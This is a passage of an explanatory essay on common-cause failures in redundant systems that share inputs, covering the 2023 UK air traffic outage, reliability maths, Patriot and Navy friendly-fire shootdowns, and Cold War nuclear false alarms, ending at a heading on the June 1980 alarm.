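# Correlated failures in automated systems that share sensors or data

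## How one bad input defeats several systems at once

Several automated systems can fail at once when they all depend on the same sensor, database, radio signal or document and it is wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as opposed to separate failures that happen to coincide. The usual protection against breakdown is redundancy, which means having more components than the task needs so that the system survives the loss of some. A spare helps against separate failures, but whether it helps against a shared cause depends on what it has in common with the component it replaces.

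The problem has occurred in air defence, nuclear warning, aviation, finance and, more recently, AI programs that check one another's work. One of the best documented cases comes from civilian air traffic control.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK, uses a primary and a backup computer to extract the UK section of each flight plan for controllers. At 08:32 on a public holiday, one of the busiest days of the year, a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris reached one of these computers at the Swanwick control centre in Hampshire, and both stopped within about 20 seconds.

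The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed a panel whose *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how the failure happened. The airline's plan listed waypoints, the named points that define a route. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added more waypoints, as it routinely does. The program at Swanwick found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for where it would leave, accepting only a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake, North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

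The program's data therefore showed the flight leaving UK airspace long before entering it. The program raised a critical exception, an error that software cannot continue past, and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data would reach a controller. The backup took over, processed the same plan in the same way and disconnected itself too.

Staff could still type plans in by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the 800 or so that the computers handled in a busy hour. Restarting did not help. The message switch that feeds the two computers deletes a plan from its queue only after the plan has been fully processed. This plan never was, so the switch sent it again each time the computers reconnected. Staff needed almost four and a half hours, and a call to the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, to remove the plan from the queue. The failure caused no safety incident, but it disrupted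 the journeys of more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### What the backup shared with the primary

The two computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in different equipment rooms. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, and the CAA panel identified this lack of software diversity as a way both could fail.

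A shared input is a signal, measurement, record or sensing environment that several systems or checks depend on. An independent source is one that the fault in question cannot reach, so a claim that a backup is independent is incomplete unless it names the fault. The Swanwick backup was independent of the primary for a power cut, a fire in one room or a severed cable, but not for a fault in the content of a flight plan, because its separate data feed delivered the identical plan.

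Both NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup existed mainly to cover hardware faults and broken connections, and it was well suited to that purpose. The panel then asked whether, once a flight plan had stopped the primary, the design should have prevented that plan from reaching the backup. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, it should have.

The original design has some merit, though. NATS (2023) pointed out in a preliminary report a week after the failure that a critical exception can come from a hardware fault as well as from program logic. After a hardware fault, it makes sense to try the same plan on the other machine. NATS also argued that the program could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, and that skipping a plan might leave a controller facing an aircraft with no data on it. That argument for stopping the primary seems to me too strong to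 dismiss.

 It is weaker as a reason for handing the plan to an identical program, which was bound to reach the same result.

### Bad inputs, shared software and cascades

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a pump stops and its neighbour burns out under the extra load. At Swanwick, the plan itself stopped both the primary and the backup, and the backup would have stopped first if it had received the plan first. The primary's shutdown did the backup no harm, but it did pass the plan on, which makes the order of events look a little like a cascade.

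The flight plan itself complied fully with international rules. Duplicate waypoint codes are a known problem in aviation, and NATS had described the right way to handle them in a design document. In its final report, NATS explained that the manufacturer had inadvertently left this logic out of the code, and that a plan had to combine at least six particular features to expose the gap. Strictly speaking, then, Swanwick was a failure of shared software. The shared input triggered it, but that input was valid, and the same defect caused it to be misread twice.

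When systems share a false signal or record, each can work flawlessly and still give the wrong answer. Correct code would have prevented the Swanwick failure, and a backup with different code might have survived it, but neither protects against a false input. Ten faultless programs written by ten different teams will all compute the wrong position from the same wrong coordinates, and only an independent source can show that the coordinates are wrong.

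Bad inputs are also harder to notice when they look plausible. The Swanwick computers stopped and set off alarms because their program checked for impossible flight plans and found one in which the aircraft left the airspace before entering it. A false but plausible value passes such a check, and every system that depends on it keeps running.

Systems with redundant components often use voting to choose one value or decision from several, by majority, median or a required number of approvals. Voting works when the wrong components are in the minority. If two of three sensors share a fault, they outvote the correct third sensor and the system uses a wrong value. This has happened on aircraft in flight.

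### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way of putting numbers on this. Take a channel, meaning one complete copy of the equipment, that fails with probability p when someone needs it. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of those failures comes from causes that strike every channel at once, while the remaining 1−β are private to the channel. Three channels all fail if the shared cause strikes, or if three private failures coincide:

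P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)³

Suppose each of three channels fails once in a hundred demands (p = 0.01) and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause that disables all three (β = 0.1). The probability of a shared failure is 0.001. The probability that all three fail separately is 0.009 cubed, which is less than a millionth. The total is about 0.001, whereas three independent channels would all fail with probability 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the probability of losing all three by a factor of a thousand.

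| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The second channel cuts the risk about ninefold, the third cuts it by another 7 per cent, and the fourth by almost nothing. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, writes that no amount of redundancy can bring the probability of total failure below the probability of the common-cause failure, and that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. Halving β, however, almost exactly halves the risk in the last two rows.

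The comparison is less dramatic for a majority vote, because two failures out of three are enough to defeat it. With the same numbers, the vote would fail about 3 times in 10,000 with independent channels and about 12 times with β = 0.1, mostly because of the shared cause.

### Where estimates of β come from

The tenth in the example comes from Jones, who gives it as the typical share of common causes among all failures. The nuclear industry has more detailed figures, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) shows how the industry arrives at them. Analysts read failure reports from US commercial reactors, judge which events had a single shared cause, and code those events into a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

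From this they estimate alpha factors, which are similar to β. Each alpha factor is the share of failure events in a group of similar components that involve a given number of them. Unlike the beta-factor model, which assumes that every shared failure disables the whole group, alpha factors can represent a cause that disables two pumps out of three. The generic estimate is 0.02 for a pair and 0.005 for the loss of all three components in a group of three.

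The figure for a pair means that, of 100 failure events, about 2 disable both components and 98 disable only one. Each component therefore fails 51 times, 49 times alone and 2 times with the other. β is the shared fraction of a component's failures, so here it is 2/51, or about 0.04, which is less than half of the 0.1 in the example.

How far should anyone rely on such a number? Not very far, I would think, is the honest reading of the data behind it.

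The estimates for pairs and for groups of three are both about half of those based on data from 1991 to 2005. Ma and Kvarfordt's probability distribution for the pair has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is larger than its mean. For many types of component, the database holds no common-cause events. The estimate then depends on the number of separate failures recorded. It stays at or near the generic figure if there are none or one, and drops well below it if there are many.

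Estimates of common-cause failure can be fragile, as those for one type of emergency pump show. Only five US pressurised-water plants have two or more turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, and those plants recorded no common-cause failures of them from 2006 to 2020. The first edition of the estimates mistakenly included plants with a single such pump, where two cannot fail together. Correcting the mistake raised the alpha factor for a pair failing to start from under 0.006 to 0.02, although the pumps' performance had not changed. The NRC has also warned that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can in some cases lead to overestimates large enough to affect decisions.

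The nuclear database excludes failures caused by equipment outside the components' own boundary. On a plain reading, that rule leaves out a case where two working pumps stay idle because one external sensor gave both a false reading. A β estimated from pump records is therefore a poor guide to systems that share data.

It is a poor guide to identical software as well. β depends on the kind of failure, and it is close to 1 when two copies of one program receive the same fatal plan. Before August 2023, the Swanwick system had processed over 15 million flight plans without losing both computers. That record was good evidence that fatal plans were rare, but not that the backup would survive one.

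### How many readings are ten readings worth?

β deals with outright failure. Many systems instead combine measurements that are all slightly wrong, hoping that the errors cancel. If n readings have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), their average is only as accurate as the average of this many unrelated readings:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

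Ten readings with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent readings. A hundred are equivalent to about 3.3, which is close to the upper limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

The reason becomes clear when each error is split into two parts, a common part c that every reading contains and a private part u that differs from one reading to the next. The average of the readings is then

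truth + c + (average of the u's)

Averaging more readings shrinks the last term, because private errors that are too high offset others that are too low, but it doesn't change c. If a single reading has error variance σ², the average has error variance ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n, and only the second term falls as n grows. With ρ = 0.3, the typical error of the average stays above 54 per cent of a single reading's error, however many sensors the designer adds.

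When an error in a shared input shifts every reading by the same amount, taking the median instead of the mean does not remove it. Comparing the readings with one another does not reveal it either, because it cancels out of every difference. If ten clocks take the time from one transmitter that runs three minutes fast, they will agree to the second, and an operator who checks each clock against the other nine will not detect the error.

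## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 and later friendly-fire shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews operating the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Before the second shootdown, two Patriot batteries and their command post all reported the same nonexistent incoming missile, and the agreement made everyone more confident that it was real. Accounts differ on whether the radars misread the F/A-18 or picked up interference, and the answer affects which safeguards could have saved the pilot.

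### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and software combines the measurements into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and presumed type. The software infers the type largely from how the object moves. A ballistic missile descends fast and steeply from a great height, while an aircraft flies more slowly and closer to level. For a ballistic missile, the control station's screen also shows estimated launch and impact points.

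Crews can also check an aircraft using IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is harder to interpret because it can be caused by an enemy aircraft, a broken transponder, a wrong code or a fault in the equipment that sends the query.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes two operating modes that determine what happens after the software classifies a track. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

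An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and far busier airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews first fired at Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to work through every step of an engagement. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives crews few chances to influence what the computer does next.

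The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. The coalition deployed about 60 fire units, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four other countries. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

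Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. For every missile Patriot crews had to shoot at, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights they had to leave alone. The crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had been trained to trust the software.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot crew shot it down near the border, killing both airmen. US Central Command investigated and concluded that the aircraft's IFF transponder had failed, causing Patriot to misidentify the jet, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and the investigators found no negligence.

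Hawley writes that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. This fits the finding of self-defence, since anti-radiation missiles were the threat that crews could engage to protect themselves. Riggs (2004) gives two other classifications in *Blue On Blue*, a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11. He cites Army sources who said the jet had appeared as a cruise missile, but he also writes that both lost aircraft had appeared as ballistic missiles.

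The software misclassified the Tornado, and the IFF query that should have corrected the error went unanswered. A dead transponder explains the lack of a reply, but it would not make the jet's flight path resemble a missile's, so the misclassification probably had a separate cause. Nothing in Central Command's finding suggests that the two failures shared an input, and the investigators did not report that another sensor had identified the Tornado correctly.

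The Defense Science Board offered a simpler explanation for how such a coincidence could happen. With 60 fire units and 41,000 flights, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very unlikely failure could then cost lives. Suppose, for illustration, that there were two million observations, that the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000, and that IFF went unanswered once in 100. If the two failures were entirely independent, both would still happen together about twice:

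2,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 2

If checks fail independently, the chance that they all fail at once is the product of their small individual probabilities, but the chance of this happening at least once grows with the number of exposures. IFF failures were also apparently not rare. The Board found that Mode IV, the version of IFF then in use, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

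### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they had crews put launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. A battery could then classify and track a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the command post for the batteries. The centre then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.

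Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the jet. Its crew also judged it to be a missile, aimed at them and the unit they were defending. According to Central Command, the matching reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

Riggs had travelled with this battalion before and during the early part of the invasion, and he relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of that night. They told him the symbol on the second battery's screen meant several batteries were tracking the missile. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. The track looked more credible than any false track the crews had seen before.

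Accounts differ on what the coordination centre ordered next. The Washington Post reported that it ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the centre's tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement and either did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automated launch of two missiles. Central Command may have summarised the order by its effect.

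The crew could have called up more data on the track, including whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the missiles launched before anyone could check. The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In automatic mode, a single order both readied the launchers and fired them. The director had thought these were separate decisions, each of which somebody could still refuse, so the standby rule had seemed to add a barrier. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

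The other F/A-18 was also nearly shot down. Riggs's sources said that a battery about 100 miles to the south had been showing it as unknown, then suddenly showed it as a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they were farther from the front and had more time. They held their fire while they examined the flight data.

### Three accounts of the false missile

Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the coordination centre mistook the jet itself for a missile. The Washington Post pointed out that the command's summary did not explain how anyone could confuse an aircraft with something so much faster.

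Hawley gives a different account, in which the system reported a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft.

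The idea of interference has some official support. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes a history of the war by the Army command responsible for Patriot. According to that history, so much electronic equipment was operating in a small area that signals interfered with one another and confused radars and communications. The command wrote only that this could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

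Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a longstanding critic of Patriot, proposed a specific mechanism. A radar works out distance from the time its pulse takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If a second, similar radar is tracking the same aircraft, its pulse also bounces off the aircraft, and some of the reflection reaches the first radar. If that reflection arrives a tenth of a millisecond after the first radar's own echo, the first radar can mistake it for an echo from another object 15 kilometres farther away. This ghost is on the same line of sight as the aircraft, so it also appears higher. A jet 15 kilometres away at a height of 9 kilometres would produce a ghost 30 kilometres away at a height of 18 kilometres, which is higher than an F/A-18 can fly.

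In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol argued that for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. His hypothesis shows how such a false track could arise, but not that one arose on 2 April.

| Account | What the radars detected | What the batteries had in common | Standing |
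|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command | The F/A-18, misread as a missile | The same aircraft, and software of the same design | Finding of the official investigation |
| Hawley | A missile track with no missile, caused by interference | The same crowded radio environment | Account by an Army specialist, with partial support from an Army history |
| Postol | A ghost of the aircraft, made by another radar's pulses | One another's transmissions | Hypothesis |

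Each account leaves something unexplained. Central Command's version explains why two radars reported an object in the same place, since an aircraft was there, but not why the software classified it as a missile. Interference can explain missile-like movement, but it less obviously explains why two batteries in different places would detect the same false missile. Under Postol's mechanism, each radar's ghost would lie behind the jet as seen from that radar, so two ghosts would not usually coincide, and the crews or the software would have had to match them rather loosely.

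The accounts also have different implications for IFF. If the radars were tracking the jet itself, a working IFF query should have identified it as friendly. If they were tracking a ghost, there was no transponder at the ghost's position to answer, and a reply from the real jet would have come from somewhere else. The system would have received no reply from the ghost, just as it would receive none from a real missile. Even a perfect IFF system is therefore an independent check on only some of the faults that could have killed White.

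The exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents may never be known. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine them, and Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The false tracks are better documented, since Riggs watched them appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion. On one occasion an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

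### What the second battery's agreement was worth

According to all three accounts, the operators' growing confidence was misplaced. The Defense Science Board's figures, combined with some invented error rates, allow a rough calculation of how much a second report should have raised that confidence.

Suppose that a battery always detects a real ballistic missile and raises a false alarm on one friendly sortie in 1,000. Over the whole war, it would have raised 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. A crew with no information beyond the alarm should have put the chance of a real missile at 9 in 50, or 18 per cent, even though the battery correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights.

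Suppose a second battery with the same error rates reports on the same objects. If its false alarms are independent of the first battery's, it will repeat only about one in 1,000 of them, and almost every alarm on which the two agree will be real. If whatever fools one battery always fools the other, the second will repeat all 41 false alarms, and its agreement won't make an alarm any more likely to be real.

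| Share of the first battery's false alarms that also fool the second | Chance that a missile is real when both report one |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| A tenth | 69% |
| Half | 30% |
| All | 18% |

The right-hand column falls quickly. If only a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, nearly a third of the missiles that both batteries report do not exist. The operators could not have known which row applied to them, because a symbol showing that several batteries are tracking a target looks the same in every case.

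The crews had some reason to suspect a common fault, because false tracks had been appearing for weeks. But they had also been told to expect heavy missile attacks around Karbala, possibly with chemical warheads, which made an alarm seem more likely to be real. They had seconds before the predicted impact, and if the missile had existed, waiting could have led to many deaths.

### Batteries with too little shared data

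The Defense Science Board came close to concluding that the batteries should have shared more data. It found that major air defence systems, such as Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships, did not routinely exchange data or match one another's tracks, although people tended to assume that they did. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak. The Board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

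The two concerns are compatible because they involve different kinds of sharing. On 2 April the batteries exchanged conclusions drawn from radars of the same type covering the same airspace. They lacked links to radars of other types in other places. An AWACS crew might have tracked the F/A-18s on their way back from their target, and there would have been no particular reason for a false track created between two Patriot radars to appear on an AWACS screen. Combining the tracks would have been difficult because nobody would have known how far their errors were related, but it would at least have given the crews a chance to see the radars disagree.

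Warnings about the fault were not shared either. According to an internal Army document on lessons from the war, quoted by Riggs, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. Sharing the experience could have reduced the problem, according to the document. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, complained that nobody had warned the aircrews that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

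Riggs's sources told him, however, that on the day after White's death the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the coordination centre and had the authority to fire on its own. Its officers no longer trusted the system, so they did not fire, and the sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The isolated crew's distrust led it to the right decision, after a crew that trusted the system and was in contact with the centre had made the wrong one. This is a single anecdote from unnamed sources, though, and distrust can also make soldiers doubt a real threat. When another battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war on 20 March, a soldier in the control station at first wondered whether the missile was real.

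### Changes to Patriot

After the F/A-18 was lost, Hawley writes, the Air Force responded by barring Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The rule was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot crews needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

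The Defense Science Board recommended more lasting changes: fixing Mode IV, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, improving data exchange, and giving operators more control over the battery. Each change would address only some of the faults.

Better IFF would have addressed the failure that Central Command identified in the Tornado case. Its value in the F/A-18 case depends on whether the radars were tracking the jet or a false target.

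A return corridor is a lane of airspace reserved for friendly aircraft, in which batteries hold their fire. It is a form of deconfliction, which keeps friendly forces apart without anyone having to recognise them, so it would protect an aircraft whose transponder had failed. But this protection depends on where the radar places a target. If interference makes a false missile appear outside the corridor, the battery may still fire, and according to Hawley, the interceptor can then home in on a real aircraft nearby.

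More operator control helps if the operator has time and knows something that the software does not. The officers who spared the second F/A-18 at least had time. On 2 April, the people at both batteries and at the coordination centre all got their picture of the sky from Patriot equipment. Hawley doubts human supervision in general. He argues that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

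According to Hawley, the Army later accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Trainees began to practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system's classifications. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and its personnel practices still moved operators on before they became fully proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded software, particularly when events departed from the script.

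### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Two decades later, a US Navy warship shot down one of the Navy's own jets. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was directing air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute of each other at two F/A-18F Super Hornets approaching the carrier to land.

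The two crew members of the leading jet ejected just before the missile struck, and both survived. The pilot of the other jet lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

According to a Navy statement in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the Super Hornets for more cruise missiles.

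The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The fullest accounts of its 152 pages come from Air Force Times and from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They describe an unusual number of things going wrong at once:

- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.
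- The ship's IFF system had several intermittent faults. Sometimes it displayed out-of-date replies, and sometimes it did not show replies in Mode 5, a newer form of military IFF than the Mode IV that had failed in Iraq.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The E-2D radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

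The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". According to The Washington Times (2025), new operators had recently taken over the watch in the ship's combat information centre, where sailors follow the air battle, and did not know about the IFF malfunction.

When a ship's own IFF system is down, a contact's failure to answer is no longer evidence that it is hostile. Suppose that friendly aircraft fail to answer a working system 2 per cent of the time, while enemy missiles never answer. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and a crew is right to treat it as strong evidence of a missile. If the system is down, both always appear silent, and the ratio falls to 1. Operators who do not know about the fault will go on treating silence as evidence.

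A fault on the ship also affects more aircraft than a fault in a transponder like the Tornado's, which could expose only that aircraft. When the Gettysburg's IFF system malfunctioned, every friendly aircraft near the ship could lose its protection at once, which probably helps explain why the crew targeted three of them. A shared input was at fault in the limited sense that the same IFF display informed several identifications, all of which were wrong.

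A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Another warship with the same software would have been a poor backup against that fault, much like the second computer at Swanwick. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in the ships' Aegis combat system.

But some sources were right. At about the time of the shots, the strike group's legal officer saw blue, friendly tracks on what others had identified as an enemy cruise missile. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain, a strike group officer, gave an order to hold fire. TWZ reports that the investigators judged that the Gettysburg's captain was wrong to fire, given everything he could have known at the time.

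Correct information existed but did not change the decision. The official explanation focuses mainly on people and preparation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. AP reported that the investigators largely blamed the sailors' poor training and excessive reliance on technology.

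On 2 April 2003, the Patriot crews were misled by agreement among related sources. The Gettysburg's crew had too little contact with sources that could have corrected them, a problem closer to the isolation the Defense Science Board had warned about.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, during heavy Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, friendly forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had hit the aircraft, and the US Congressional Research Service counts all three as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), an article on a Brazilian aviation site.

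Much less is known about the cause. In late September 2026, Valduga wrote that the investigation was still under way and that the reasons for the misidentification had not been fully explained. He also reported that outside specialists who examined images of the incident believed an F/A-18 fighter had fired the missile that hit at least one of the F-15Es, though this is not an official finding. Kuwait's air force flies F/A-18s, so the specialists' view is compatible with Central Command's statement if "air defences" includes fighters as well as ground batteries.

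The loss of three aircraft in one incident resembles a common-cause failure, and it could have happened in several ways. If ground batteries and fighters fired separately based on the same wrong tracks, a shared input caused several systems to fail. If one pilot misidentified all three jets, one person made the same mistake three times, and no backup need have failed. A fault in IFF could have contributed in either case. Central Command's statement does not include enough detail to determine which of these happened, or whether any other sensor showed the F-15Es as friendly.

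## False missile warnings and the rule of two kinds of sensor

Patriot crews in Iraq had seconds to decide whether a missile track was real. Officers who watch for nuclear attack have minutes, and they have also received false warnings. American command posts displayed nonexistent Soviet launches in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet bunker displayed nonexistent American launches in September 1983.

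The main American safeguard against such errors is dual phenomenology. In the strict form of this rule, commanders treat an attack as confirmed only after two sensors that rely on different physics have detected it. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while ground radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile. Sunlight on a cloud may set off a satellite's infrared sensor, but a radar would not detect it. The rule works well against errors that begin at one sensor, but the errors in 1979 and 1980 began in the computers that handled the sensors' data.

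### How a warning reached the command posts

Two US senators investigated the 1980 alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe four main command posts:

- the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado
- the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers
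- the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon
- the Pentagon centre's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland

The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD. These included the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the radars that would be the first to detect intercontinental missiles. NORAD's computers analysed all the data and sent the results to the other posts.

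According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), duty officers outside NORAD had two sets of displays. One showed direct data from some of the sensors, and the other showed NORAD's analysis of data from all of them. An officer could check the analysis against data that had bypassed NORAD's computers.

Ambiguous detections were common. In 1979 the posts held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. If NORAD's commander could not rule out a threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. This happened four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The president would join only at the next level, the missile attack conference, and nobody had ever convened one.

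### The exercise data of 9 November 1979

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie showed a massive Soviet attack. SAC's screens showed it too. The physicist David Wright notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that a warning at so many posts did not look like a local glitch.

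But all the posts were displaying output from the same computer system. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow entered the live warning system. The system then sent the warning out automatically, as designed.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this account a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of testing had not reproduced the precise fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

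The other posts would show any attack that NORAD's computer reported, whether real or simulated, so their matching displays could not confirm that an attack was real.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such anomalies in less than a minute. Brown stressed that the satellites and radars were working normally. Otherwise, the lack of detections would not have been evidence that the warning was false.

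According to Brown, the officers conclusively judged the attack to be false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's all-clear at eight minutes. By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president.

The best-known story about the 9 November alarm may partly describe a different one. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls on 9 November, but that day's alarm began at nearly 9 a.m. A 3 a.m. call better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980,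 which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

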